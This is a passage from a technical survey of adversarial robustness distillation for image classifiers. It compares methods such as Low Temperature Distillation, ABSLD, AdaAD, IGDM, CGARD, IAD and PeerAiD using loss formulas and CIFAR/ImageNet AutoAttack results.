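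In a 200-epoch run of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the similarity rose until epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked. By the end of the run, the network had overfitted and the similarity had dropped sharply. With distillation, the best and last checkpoints hardly differed. The same pattern appeared with other datasets, architectures and types of perturbation. This is only a correlation, because a network that memorises its training images also changes in many other ways.

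A soft label could also do harm if the teacher's uncertainty were noise. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) tested this with several robust teachers by training a student from each with RSLAD, attacking the student on the CIFAR-10 training images, and giving the resulting images to the teacher. Even on the fifth of images where the teacher was least certain, its top class was correct more than 94% of the time. However, these images came from the teacher's training set, and a correct top class does not show that the remaining probabilities are accurate.

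### Low Temperature Distillation

Natural labels can be useful if they apply only to clean images. Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, replaced the hard label in TRADES with the softened output of a naturally trained teacher. Their method, Low Temperature Distillation, has the loss

CE(S(x), T_τ(x)) + λ · KL(S(x) || S(x'))

where the cross-entropy now takes a soft label as its target and λ is about 6. The teacher has the student's architecture and at least 94.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Because the second term is the same as in TRADES, the teacher's labels never serve as direct targets for attacked images, unlike the natural labels in the RSLAD and ARD experiments.

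Only the teacher's output is softened, and the student's temperature stays at 1 in both training and testing. This avoids the temperature mismatch that caused gradient masking in defensive distillation.

The teacher's temperature still has to be low. If a teacher's logit for the correct class is 10 higher than for each of nine other classes, the correct class gets 99.96% of the probability at a temperature of 1. At 5, it gets 45% and each other class gets 6%. At 15, it gets 18% and each other class gets 9%. The table gives Chen and Lee's results for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10.

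| Teacher's temperature | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, hard labels | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| 3 | 85.48% | 55.03% |
| 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| 8 | 85.23% | 54.63% |
| 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |

Robustness varies by only 1.5 points between temperatures of 1 and 10, but collapses at higher temperatures. At those temperatures, the student's robust accuracy was almost 100% during training, but AutoAttack reduced it to zero, a clear sign of gradient masking. Chen and Lee attribute the collapse to the probability that high-temperature labels assign to irrelevant classes.

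The two-point gain over TRADES probably overstates the value of soft labels. The student already scores 1.3 points more than TRADES at a temperature of 1, where the labels are nearly hard. Much of that 1.3-point gap may come from differences in training settings, because the TRADES figure is from the original 2019 network.

Soft labels seem to help more when there are more classes. When Chen and Lee added their method to adversarial weight perturbation, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 56.17% to 56.90% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.86% to 31.13% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 also rose by four points. On ImageNet at 4/255, a wide ResNet-50 reached 42.08%, compared with 38.14% for an earlier network of the same architecture. Hard labels poorly describe ImageNet's many pictures of several objects and its near-duplicate classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

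Chen and Lee also tried an adversarially trained teacher but rejected it because the student's clean accuracy fell below 82% on CIFAR-10. Their loss uses the teacher's labels to control clean accuracy, so a teacher that is accurate on clean images suits this loss better.

### Label sharpness and the weakest classes

Robust accuracy varies widely between classes, which an average does not show. *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with RSLAD on CIFAR-10 scores 51.25% under AutoAttack overall but only 25.50% on its worst class. An attacker who can choose which images to tamper with would target the weak classes.

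Sharper labels for a class train the network more strongly on that class. If the student gives the correct class 40%, the gradient for that class's logit is 0.55 in size when the target is 95% and 0.25 when it is 65%. Zhao and colleagues tested this effect without a teacher, using adversarial training on smoothed labels. Changing the smoothing strength γ from 0.2 for every class to 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy under PGD on the two worst classes, from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. Average robust accuracy barely changed, from 52.12% to 52.36%.

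Anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD) applies the same principle to RSLAD by giving each class its own teacher temperature. All temperatures start at 1. After each pass through the data, the temperature for class k becomes

τ_k ← τ_k − η · (R_k − R̄) / max_j |R_j − R̄|

Here R_k is the student's cross-entropy on attacked images of class k, R̄ is the average over classes, and η starts at 0.1. If three classes have losses of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6, their temperatures become 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Temperatures are usually limited to between 0.5 and 5. A second set of temperatures, based on the losses for clean images, softens the labels in the clean term.

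At the temperature limits, a hard class can end up with a sharper label than an easy class, even though the teacher was much less certain about the hard one. A teacher output of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for a hard class becomes (0.66, 0.24, 0.11) at a temperature of 0.5, while an output of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for an easy class becomes (0.47, 0.26, 0.26) at a temperature of 5.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack. Each method's results come from its checkpoint with the highest mean of average and worst-class robustness. The third row is from the extended version of the work, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which also gives hard classes more weight in the loss and a larger attack radius.

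| Student | Method | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | RSLAD | 51.25% | 25.50% |
| ResNet-18 | ABSLD | 50.25% | 31.00% |
| ResNet-18 | ABSLD with class weights and radii | 49.17% | 35.00% |
| MobileNetV2 | RSLAD | 50.67% | 23.90% |
| MobileNetV2 | ABSLD | 48.71% | 30.30% |

ABSLD gains 5.5 to 6.4 points on the worst class and loses one to two points on average. On CIFAR-100, the worst tenth of classes improve from 3.7% to 5.6% with ResNet-18 and from 3.3% to 6.7% with MobileNetV2, but they still have almost no robustness. Zhao and colleagues also prove that sharper labels for the harder class narrow the gap between classes, but the proof covers only two classes and treats all of training as a single gradient step, so the experiments are better evidence.

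Changing the labels worked better than only reweighting classes in the loss. Fair-RSLAD, which gives vulnerable classes more weight in the RSLAD loss, scored 25.40% on the worst class, no better than RSLAD. Zhao and colleagues also tested label smoothing without a teacher. With uniform smoothing, ResNet-18 scored 47.16% on average and 18.00% on its worst class. Adjusting the smoothing for each class lowered the average to 46.09% but raised the worst-class score to 25.70%. With a robust teacher's labels, the scores were 50.25% and 31.00%. Label sharpness therefore mainly affects how robustness is spread across classes, while the teacher's probabilities improve both the average and the worst class.

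Sharpening labels for hard classes can be consistent with Lee and Chung's finding that confident labels on images the student cannot learn robustly cause overfitting, because a hard class still contains many images the student can learn. But ABSLD uses one temperature per class, so it also sharpens the labels of the images the student cannot learn, which may contribute to the loss in average robustness.

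Later methods use class-level adjustments for other purposes. *FERD* (2025) distils robustness using generated images instead of the original training data, and generates more images for classes on which the teacher is easily fooled. *E-SMAD* (2026) trains several students from one teacher, each with a different set of class temperatures, so that they make different errors and are more robust when their predictions are combined.

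## Attacks that involve the teacher, and matching how its output changes

ARD and RSLAD both use the teacher's output on the clean image, T(x), as the target for every attacked image in the ball around x. The alternative is to run the teacher on the attacked image x' as well and train the student to match T(x').

The main argument for T(x') is that the right output may change within the ball. A perturbation can make an image more ambiguous, and a good classifier should then become less certain. Suppose the teacher's output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean image and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) on an attacked one. A student that copied the teacher exactly throughout the ball would still have an ARD loss of 0.10 on the attacked image, so training would push it away from the teacher and towards a constant output. With T(x') as the target, its loss would be zero. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in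 *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* that fixed labels make students too smooth in this way, which worsens the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

However, a perfect copy would also repeat every mistake the teacher makes under attack. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (2021), which introduced IAD, reports that the teacher's accuracy on the student's adversarial examples falls as training goes on.

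Computing T(x') also takes a lot of arithmetic. The attacked images change as the student trains, so an engineer cannot compute the teacher's outputs in advance. An attack that needs gradients from both a WideResNet-34-10 teacher and a MobileNetV2 student takes about 70 times as much arithmetic as an attack on the student alone.

### AdaAD

Ideally, student and teacher would agree at every point in every ball. Nobody can check every point, so the method of Huang and colleagues, adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD), reduces the largest disagreement it can find. The attack looks for

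x* = the x' in the ball that maximises KL(T(x') || S(x'))

and the weight update minimises

(1 − α) · KL(T(x) || S(x)) + α · KL(T_τ(x*) || S_τ(x*))

Huang and colleagues write the student's output first, but *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* gives both losses with the teacher's output first. The experiments set α = 1, which removes the clean term, so neither the attack nor the update uses hard labels.

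The search is ordinary ten-step PGD, except that both networks process the current x' at each step and the gradient flows back to the pixels through both. The result need not be an adversarial example. Where student and teacher make the same mistake with the same probabilities, their disagreement is zero, so the search does not favor those points. *MMARD* (2025) also replaces the fixed label in the attack, on the grounds that a robust teacher's clean predictions lie far from its decision boundary.

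AdaAD works with a much larger training radius than methods with fixed labels. Huang and colleagues raised the radius from 8/255 to 32/255 for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 and still tested them at 8/255. With the other methods, clean accuracy fell below 60% and AutoAttack accuracy below 40%, probably because a constant output is an unreasonable target over so large a ball. AdaAD's clean accuracy hardly changed, and its AutoAttack accuracy rose from 51.37% to 54.23% with a WideResNet-34-20 teacher and from 50.06% to 52.86% with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher. The second student was therefore more robust than its teacher, which scores 51.79%.

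At the usual radius, AdaAD's advantage over RSLAD depends on the student and the dataset. The table compares their results in three papers, which used different teachers. Each pair of figures gives AutoAttack accuracy for RSLAD, then AdaAD.

| Dataset | Student | Huang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 48.66% / 51.37% | 52.13% / 52.79% | 51.49% / 52.02% |
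| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 46.75% / 47.66% | 50.44% / 51.36% | 50.28% / 49.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 27.77% / 26.74% | 26.94% / 27.81% | 28.00% / 27.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 24.56% / 25.91% | 26.85% / 25.03% | 26.94% / 25.55% |

AdaAD is more robust than RSLAD in seven of the twelve comparisons. Its largest lead, 2.7 points, comes from the paper that introduced AdaAD, where RSLAD trained for 200 passes through the data instead of its usual 300. In the two later papers, AdaAD is behind RSLAD by 1.8 and 1.4 points for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100. When there are many classes, a small student may be unable to match how a large teacher's output changes within the ball around each input.

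The gain in clean accuracy is more consistent. AdaAD scores higher in all twelve comparisons, by 0.8 to 5.4 points, as expected if fixed labels make students too smooth.

### Why T(x') failed in ARD and worked in AdaAD

Goldblum and colleagues found that changing the target to T(x') lowered both accuracies, but they kept ARD's attack. AdaAD changes the attack as well.

An ordinary attack works poorly with T(x') as the target because adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so where the student is most wrong, the teacher tends to err in the same direction. For example, a student might output (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) on the attacked image. Given the teacher outputs from the start of this section, the gradient on the student's logits is (−0.3, 0.3, 0) with T(x) as the target and (−0.1, 0.1, 0) with T(x'), so the correction is only a third as large with T(x'). AdaAD's attack avoids such points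 because the two networks nearly agree there.

*AdvFunMatch* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposed almost the same method as AdaAD and tested the attack separately from the target. All the ResNet-18 students in the table trained on CIFAR-10 with T(x') as the target for attacked images. Their teacher was a WideResNet-28-10 with 67.31% accuracy under AutoAttack.

| What the training attack maximises | Steps | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
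|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with the hard label, as in ARD | 10 | 85.42% | 48.99% |
| Distance from T(x), as in RSLAD | 10 | 84.99% | 49.58% |
| Disagreement, without the teacher's gradients | 10 | 84.36% | 49.96% |
| Disagreement, with the teacher's gradients | 10 | 86.67% | 52.53% |
| Disagreement, without the teacher's gradients | 2 | 81.50% | 44.81% |
| Disagreement, with the teacher's gradients | 2 | 87.93% | 51.47% |

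In the same paper, ARD reached 49.18% under AutoAttack and RSLAD reached 49.03%, both with T(x) as the target. Switching to T(x') while keeping roughly the same attack therefore changed robust accuracy by only −0.2 and +0.6 points. Most of the improvement came from using the teacher's gradients to search for disagreement.

The teacher's gradients matter because its output changes as the attack alters the image. Suppose that shifting an image slightly raises the same logit by the same amount in both networks. Their disagreement stays the same, but if the attack treats the teacher's output as constant at each step, its gradient will indicate that the disagreement grows. The attack then wastes steps on changes that affect both networks alike. This may also explain why Zi and colleagues got poor results when they used T(x') in RSLAD's attack, if they left out the teacher's gradients.

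The quality of the teacher probably matters too. Lee and colleagues ran AdaAD on CIFAR-100 with an ordinary attack on the student, close to the combination that Goldblum and colleagues had rejected. With three recent robust teachers, ResNet-18 scored 25.62%, 26.57% and 23.37% under AutoAttack, slightly more than the 24.77%, 25.74% and 23.18% it scored with ARD. These teachers are more robust than those available in 2019, so their outputs on attacked images are more often worth copying.

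### The cost of running the teacher in the attack

Lee and colleagues also measured how much time and memory the teacher's gradients take. With a WideResNet-28-10 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, one pass through CIFAR-100 took 10.6 minutes and 4.7 gigabytes of memory with AdaAD's attack, and 2.3 minutes and 2.1 gigabytes with an attack on the student alone. Over 200 passes, the totals are 35 hours and 7.5 hours. Training with the student-only attack lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.06% to 25.62%.

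To save time, Wu, Zhou and colleagues take two large steps of 8/255 instead of ten small ones. Their search takes two forward and backward passes through each network, while an ordinary attack takes ten through the student, so theirs is faster if a pass through the teacher takes less than four times as long as one through the student. With a ResNet-18 teacher and a MobileNetV2 student, generating the training images for one epoch took 35 seconds, compared with 98 for the ordinary attack. With a WideResNet-28-10 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, their search was slower, taking 94 seconds compared with 56.

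Using two steps lowers robust accuracy by about one point in the table above. Wu, Zhou and colleagues recovered this loss by enlarging the radius for each image by a random amount of up to 6/255, which raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.47% to 52.40%.

Stronger data augmentation helped much more. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised the result to 57.02%. Training for 1,000 epochs with CutMix and a second kind of augmentation gave 89.08% clean accuracy and 58.30% under AutoAttack. AutoAugment, another form of augmentation, added 3.0 points to AdvFunMatch, 3.3 to RSLAD and 1.3 to ARD, but only 0.2 to adversarial training with hard labels. The benefit therefore seems to come from having a teacher label the altered images, whether or not the teacher is also given the attacked versions.

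### IGDM: matching the change between two points

Another approach trains the student to match how the teacher's output changes inside the ball. Lee and colleagues do this with the indirect gradient distillation module (IGDM), an extra loss term that works with most other methods.

Let v(x) be the teacher's logits and δ a small perturbation. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

v(x + δ) ≈ v(x) + J_T · δ

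v(x − δ) ≈ v(x) − J_T · δ

where J_T is a matrix that holds the gradient of every logit with respect to every pixel value. Subtracting one line from the other removes v(x):

v(x + δ) − v(x − δ) ≈ 2 · J_T · δ

The same holds for the student's logits z(x) and its own matrix J_S. If the two differences match for enough different perturbations, the two matrices must match as well. IGDM therefore adds this term to the loss:

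D( v(x + δ) − v(x − δ), z(x + δ) − z(x − δ) )

D measures the distance between the two differences. Lee and colleagues use a KL divergence and report nearly identical results with other measures. They set δ to the perturbation that the training attack has just found, so x + δ is the attacked image x'. Outputs change a lot in that direction, which makes a mismatch easy to detect, and the direction varies during training.

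In the one-dimensional example, the teacher is t(x) = x and the student is s(x) = x + 5 sin(πx). With δ = 0.1, the teacher's logit changes by 0.2 between x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, and the student's changes by −2.89. Dividing by 0.2 gives slopes of 1 and −14.5, close to the true values of 1 and −14.7 at x = 1.

KDIGA matches gradients directly, but only those of a single number, the cross-entropy. IGDM compares all the logits, though along only one direction at a time, and does not require gradients of gradients. It can still miss differences between the student and the teacher. For example, the student s(x) = x − 5 sin²(πx), on which KDIGA failed, changes by exactly 0.2 between 0.9 and 1.1, just as the teacher does. IGDM is added to another method, whose loss has to penalize such errors by comparing the outputs themselves.

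The derivation also assumes that both networks are nearly linear within the ball. Lee and colleagues added random noise of up to 8/255 to CIFAR-100 images and found that the linear approximation's error was only 1.2% to 1.6% of the size of the output for three robust teachers. The error stayed small while students trained on adversarial examples but grew during ordinary training. Random noise is a lenient test, because an attack can find directions in which a network is much less linear.

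### What IGDM adds to other methods

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy without IGDM, then with it. The teacher is a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-100 (38.83%) and a WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-10 (56.94%).

| Base method | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 18.86% / 29.16% | 21.58% / 27.28% | 41.12% / 49.63% |
| TRADES | 22.02% / 25.50% | 20.62% / 22.05% | 47.09% / 48.83% |
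| ARD | 24.77% / 28.79% | 24.33% / 27.50% | 49.49% / 50.20% |
| RSLAD | 26.76% / 29.78% | 26.18% / 29.32% | 52.13% / 53.10% |
| AdaAD | 28.06% / 30.32% | 23.80% / 27.43% | 52.79% / 54.02% |

Adding IGDM to existing distillation methods raises robust accuracy by two to four points on CIFAR-100 and about one point on CIFAR-10, with little change in clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, it raises ARD's robust accuracy from 19.48% to 20.57% and AdaAD's from 20.60% to 21.17%.

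The most surprising result is for adversarial training, where the student learns the classes from hard labels and uses the teacher only to match how its output changes. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained this way ends up more robust than with ARD. The ten-point gain is inflated, because the baseline of 18.86% is close to what Wu, Wang and Chen measured for an overfitted network at the end of training. Their best checkpoint reached 24.95%.

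Lee and colleagues chose IGDM's weight by grid search for each combination but kept the other methods' published settings, which favours IGDM. The choice of weight hardly matters for ARD on CIFAR-100, where every weight from 20 to 300 gave between 27.85% and 28.79%. Tuning could more easily explain the gains of one point or less on CIFAR-10. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting* tested 15 teachers with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. IGDM beat AdaAD by a median of only 0.2 points, and both did badly with overconfident teachers.

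Three further experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the same teacher:

- **Direct gradient matching.** Adding a penalty on the difference between the networks' input gradients to ARD gave at most 25.33%, compared with 28.79% for IGDM. A large penalty brought the gradients closer together, but clean accuracy fell as low as 43%. Lee and colleagues suggest that pixel-level gradients are too hard to match directly.
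- **No teacher in the extra term.** Replacing the teacher's difference with zero trains the student to give the same output at both points, much as TRADES does. This gave at most 25.98%, and clean accuracy fell to 52%. The way the teacher's output changes is therefore useful information, and a constant output is a poor substitute for it.
- **No teacher in the attack.** AdaAD with IGDM reached 29.34% when the attack used the student alone. That is more than AdaAD's 28.06% with its full attack, and a pass through the data took 3.4 minutes instead of 10.6.

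The last result makes IGDM the less compute-intensive way to use the teacher inside the ball. The teacher processes two more images per training example, but only once, after the attack has finished.

### CGARD: a second point chosen for the teacher

AdaAD evaluates both networks at the same point. Li and colleagues give each network its own point in a later method, collaboratively guided adversarial robust distillation (CGARD). The attacked image x' is for the student, and a second image x'' in the same ball is for the teacher. The attack searches for both at once:

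maximise ½ · [KL(S(x') || T(x'')) + KL(T(x'') || S(x'))]

subject to CE(T(x''), y) ≤ CE(T(x), y)

The constraint requires the teacher to give the correct class at least as much probability on x'' as on the clean image. Both images start very close to x and take ten PGD steps. After each step, the method resets x'' to x if the new point violates the constraint.

The student then trains on x' with two targets:

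(1 − α) · KL(T(x'') || S(x')) + α · KL(T(x') || S(x'))

with α = 0.7. Both terms have the same prediction, so their combined gradient is the same as for a single target that mixes the two teacher outputs. If T(x') is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and T(x'') is (0.8, 0.13, 0.07), the mixed target is about (0.59, 0.32, 0.09). CGARD therefore follows the teacher's output at the attacked point but shifts it towards the correct class. Hard labels return in a weak form, through the constraint.

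Li and colleagues justify x'' with a bound. If the teacher's logits change by at most L per unit of perturbation, a lower cross-entropy guarantees that an attacker must move the image further to change the teacher's prediction. The bound shows that the teacher is more secure at x'', but not that its output there is a better target for x', so the case for CGARD depends on the experiments.

The teacher in these experiments is a WideResNet-34-10 with 54.33% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 29.19% on CIFAR-100. Its training method, squeeze training, also uses pairs of high-loss and low-loss images, but with a single network. Li and colleagues reran all the baselines: adversarial training, TRADES, squeeze training, ARD, RSLAD, IAD, AdaAD and PeerAiD, in which a tutor network helps train the student. The table shows the four strongest methods, with clean accuracy first and AutoAttack accuracy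 second.

| Dataset | Student | RSLAD | AdaAD | PeerAiD | CGARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 82.98% / 51.49% | 84.28% / 52.02% | 82.63% / 50.25% | 82.96% / 52.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 83.11% / 50.28% | 83.86% / 49.95% | 82.12% / 48.76% | 82.19% / 50.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 56.55% / 28.00% | 58.91% / 27.80% | 56.76% / 27.97% | 56.93% / 28.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 56.78% / 26.94% | 57.95% / 25.55% | 56.67% / 26.92% | 56.79% / 27.66% |

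CGARD is the most robust in all four settings, but its lead over the next best method is only 0.4 to 0.7 points, and Li and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs. It is also 1.2 to 2.0 points less accurate than AdaAD on clean inputs, where AdaAD has its main advantage.

The joint search contributes more than the double target. When Li and colleagues found x'' first and then attacked the student with x'' fixed, ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.01% instead of 52.46%, though clean accuracy was 1.3 points higher. With the joint search, AutoAttack accuracy was 51.84% with T(x'') as the only target and 51.83% with only T(x'), so the choice between them again made almost no difference.

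CGARD's baselines do not include IGDM, although IGDM's reported gains over AdaAD are larger than CGARD's for three of the four combinations of student and dataset. CGARD also needs the teacher's gradients at every attack step, so it should take at least as long to train as AdaAD.

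## Teachers that misjudge the student's adversarial examples, and how far to trust them

When a student trains to match T(x'), the teacher's mistakes on attacked images become part of the student's target. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* argues that these mistakes grow more frequent during training, so a student should trust its teacher only in part. The argument has four steps:

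1. Adversarial training prepared the teacher for attacks on its own weights.
2. During distillation the attacks target the student instead, so the teacher has never seen the resulting images.
3. As the student becomes more robust, its adversarial examples get harder, and the teacher misclassifies more of them.
4. The teacher's soft labels therefore become less reliable, and the student should depend on them less.

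*Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* shows that on CIFAR-10, the teacher's accuracy on the student's adversarial examples falls during training. As training continues, the teacher correctly classifies both the clean and attacked versions of fewer images, and only the clean version of more images. In *PeerAiD*, Jung, Jang and colleagues (2024) saw the same decline on CIFAR-100, with a further drop when they cut the learning rate. Their ResNet-18 teacher scored 57.30% on clean test images but only 39.46% on the student's adversarial examples.

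The second step is weaker than it seems. The teacher was trained on the worst perturbations its training attack found in the ball around each image, and the student's x' lies in the same ball. If x' fools the teacher, the teacher wasn't robust on that image, so its accuracy on student-made examples can't fall below its true robust accuracy. The teacher in the CIFAR-100 experiment scored 24.15% under a direct PGD-20 attack, so the student's examples were still much easier for it than examples made to fool it directly.

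Some of the most robust recent teachers seem to misjudge few of the student's adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* found that these teachers' outputs on the student's adversarial training images were often confident and close to the true label.

### Introspective adversarial distillation

Introspective adversarial distillation (IAD) starts from three cases:

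- **The teacher is right on both x and x'.** The student trusts it fully.
- **The teacher is right on x but wrong on x'.** The student trusts it partly and also uses its own prediction on the clean image.
- **The teacher is wrong on both.** The student relies on its own clean prediction alone.

In place of a strict sorting, IAD computes a trust weight from the probability that the teacher gives the correct class on the attacked image:

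w = T_y(x')^β

The main version, IAD-I, then minimises

KL(T(x) || S(x')) + (1 − w) · KL(S(x) || S(x'))

The first term is the one from ARD, and the second is the self-distillation term from TRADES. The temperature is 1 in the main experiments, and the attack maximises cross-entropy with the hard label, as in ARD. An early version of the paper also multiplied the first term, the teacher's, by w, and Zi and colleagues list the loss in that form. The final version leaves that term at full weight.

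At the usual setting, β = 0.1, w varies very little. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on x', then w is 0.9^0.1, or about 0.99, and the self-distillation term gets a weight of 0.01. If the probability is 0.2, w is still 0.85 and the self-distillation weight is 0.15. With β = 1, those self-distillation weights would be 0.1 and 0.8. At β = 0.1, w drops below one half only when the teacher gives the correct class a probability below 0.001.

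The effect on the student's target is correspondingly small. If T(x) is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), S(x) is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and T_y(x') is 0.2, the gradient on the attacked logits is the same as for a single target of about (0.69, 0.21, 0.10) with a total weight of 1.15.

The loss doesn't quite implement the three cases either. When the teacher misclassifies the clean image, the term for its wrong label T(x) still gets full weight.

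The student's predictions are poor early in training, so IAD-I sets w to 1 for the first 60 of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and the first 80 on CIFAR-100. A second version, IAD-II, builds on the two-teacher method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in which a robust teacher and a naturally trained one both label the attacked image. IAD-II multiplies the robust teacher's term by w and adds the same self-distillation term as IAD-I.

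### Does ARD's label depend on the teacher's accuracy on x'?

The teacher's falling accuracy on the student's adversarial examples doesn't make the labels in ARD and IAD-I any worse, because both methods take the teacher's label T(x) from the clean image x. These labels are fixed before training starts, and they are wrong only when the teacher misjudges the clean image. If the first class is correct and the teacher predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on x but (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) on the adversarial example x', ARD still trains the student towards the correct class.

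The argument does apply to methods that use T(x') as a target, such as IAD-II and AdaAD. Huang and colleagues combine AdaAD and IAD into AdaIAD for this reason. For IAD-I, a low T_y(x') could at most be a sign that an image is hard and that a confident label might be too difficult for the student to match. That would justify softening the label, but it wouldn't mean the teacher's label was wrong.

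The ablations in the IAD paper agree with this reading. Multiplying the T(x) term by w, which reduces trust in T(x) where the teacher fails on x', made students slightly less robust. ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 52.14% to 51.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.40% to 27.32% on CIFAR-100, and a similar student's fell from 23.40% to 22.68% on Tiny-ImageNet. When the target was T(x'), reducing trust on the teacher's mistakes helped, but only raised accuracy from 51.36% to 51.49%.

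IAD-I's gain over ARD seems to come mostly from the extra TRADES term, which needs no measure of trust in the teacher. Giving that term a constant weight of 1 raised accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 from 52.14% to 54.14% and lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 80.04%. A weight of 4 gave 55.78% under PGD-20 and 77.34% on clean images. Much of the gain disappears under a PGD attack whose loss is based on differences between logits. Accuracy under that attack was 50.74% without the term, 50.88% with a weight of 1 and 51.29% with a weight of 4. AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 48.26% and 48.73% as β rose from 0.01 to 1, with no clear trend.

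### IAD against ARD

IAD-I beat ARD under AutoAttack in all eight of the original CIFAR comparisons, but by only 0.25 to 0.71 points. The teacher and student shared an architecture, either ResNet-18 or WideResNet-34-10. Clean accuracy fell in seven of the eight, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, and an epoch with ResNet-18 took 182 seconds instead of 156.

Other researchers found no consistent gain when small students learned from larger teachers. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for ARD, then IAD, from Zi and colleagues and from Park and Min's *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (2024).

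| Dataset | Student | Zi and colleagues | Park and Min |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 49.19% / 49.10% | 48.62% / 48.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 48.34% / 48.40% | 46.48% / 45.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 25.65% / 25.12% | 26.04% / 26.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 25.53% / 25.74% | 24.20% / 24.07% |

IAD is ahead in four of the eight comparisons and behind in four. Park and Min found larger leads over ARD on CIFAR-10 with Chen and Lee's WideResNet-34-20 as the teacher, of 1.8 points for ResNet-18 and 3.1 for MobileNetV2. But with the same teacher and a ResNet-18 student, *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting* reports 48.78% for ARD and 48.67% for IAD.

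The same paper also tested two very confident teachers on CIFAR-10, and ARD and IAD never differed by more than 0.14 points. This is consistent with the formula, because a teacher that gives the correct class nearly all the probability on x' has a trust weight close to 1, which turns IAD-I into ARD. The paper's own method, SAAD, does the opposite, giving more weight to images for which the teacher's prediction on x' is uncertain.

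### PeerAiD: a tutor trained on the student's examples

PeerAiD tries to get better labels for the student's adversarial examples instead of trusting poor ones less. It has no pretrained teacher. A second network, the peer (P), starts from random weights and trains alongside the student. For each batch, the method attacks the student by maximising KL(P(x) || S(x')), then updates both networks on the same attacked images. The peer's loss is

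γ₁ · CE(P(x'), y) + γ₂ · τ² · KL(S(x') || P(x'))

and the student's is

λ₁ · CE(S(x'), y) + λ₂ · τ² · KL(P(x') || S(x')) + λ₃ · τ² · KL(S(x) || S(x'))

The attack never targets the peer, so the peer learns to withstand only attacks on the student. Jung and colleagues compared the peer with two pretrained teachers on CIFAR-100, using ResNet-18 throughout. The last column shows how accurate each teacher's student is under attack.

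| Teacher | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attacks on itself | Accuracy on the student's examples | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | 75.63% | 0.00% | 69.19% | 29.69% |
| Adversarially trained | 57.30% | 24.15% | 39.46% | 24.48% |
| Naturally trained | 75.48% | 0.00% | 43.05% | 14.39% |

The peer classifies the student's adversarial examples x' far better than the other two teachers, and its student is the most robust. But the naturally trained teacher is also more accurate on x' than the adversarially trained one, yet its student is ten points less robust than that teacher's. Accuracy on x' is therefore not enough to make a good teacher.

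The student also probably learns little from the peer's predictions on x'. The supplement to *PeerAiD* sets λ₂, the weight on imitating P(x'), to zero for both CIFAR datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, λ₂ is a thousandth of the weight on the hard label. The training commands in the public code likewise set one of the student's three weights to zero on CIFAR. With these settings, the peer affects the student mainly through the attack, which uses the peer's label for the clean image. The student's loss is then an adversarial training loss plus a TRADES term.

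Even so, the measured gains are larger than IAD's. Under AutoAttack, ResNet-18 scored 52.57% on CIFAR-10, against 51.03% for the best competing method. The corresponding scores were 27.33% and 25.96% on CIFAR-100, and 21.67% and 20.01% on Tiny-ImageNet. Part of the improvement comes from averaging the student's weights late in training. Without averaging, the Tiny-ImageNet score drops to 20.00%, about the same as the best competitor, which did use it.

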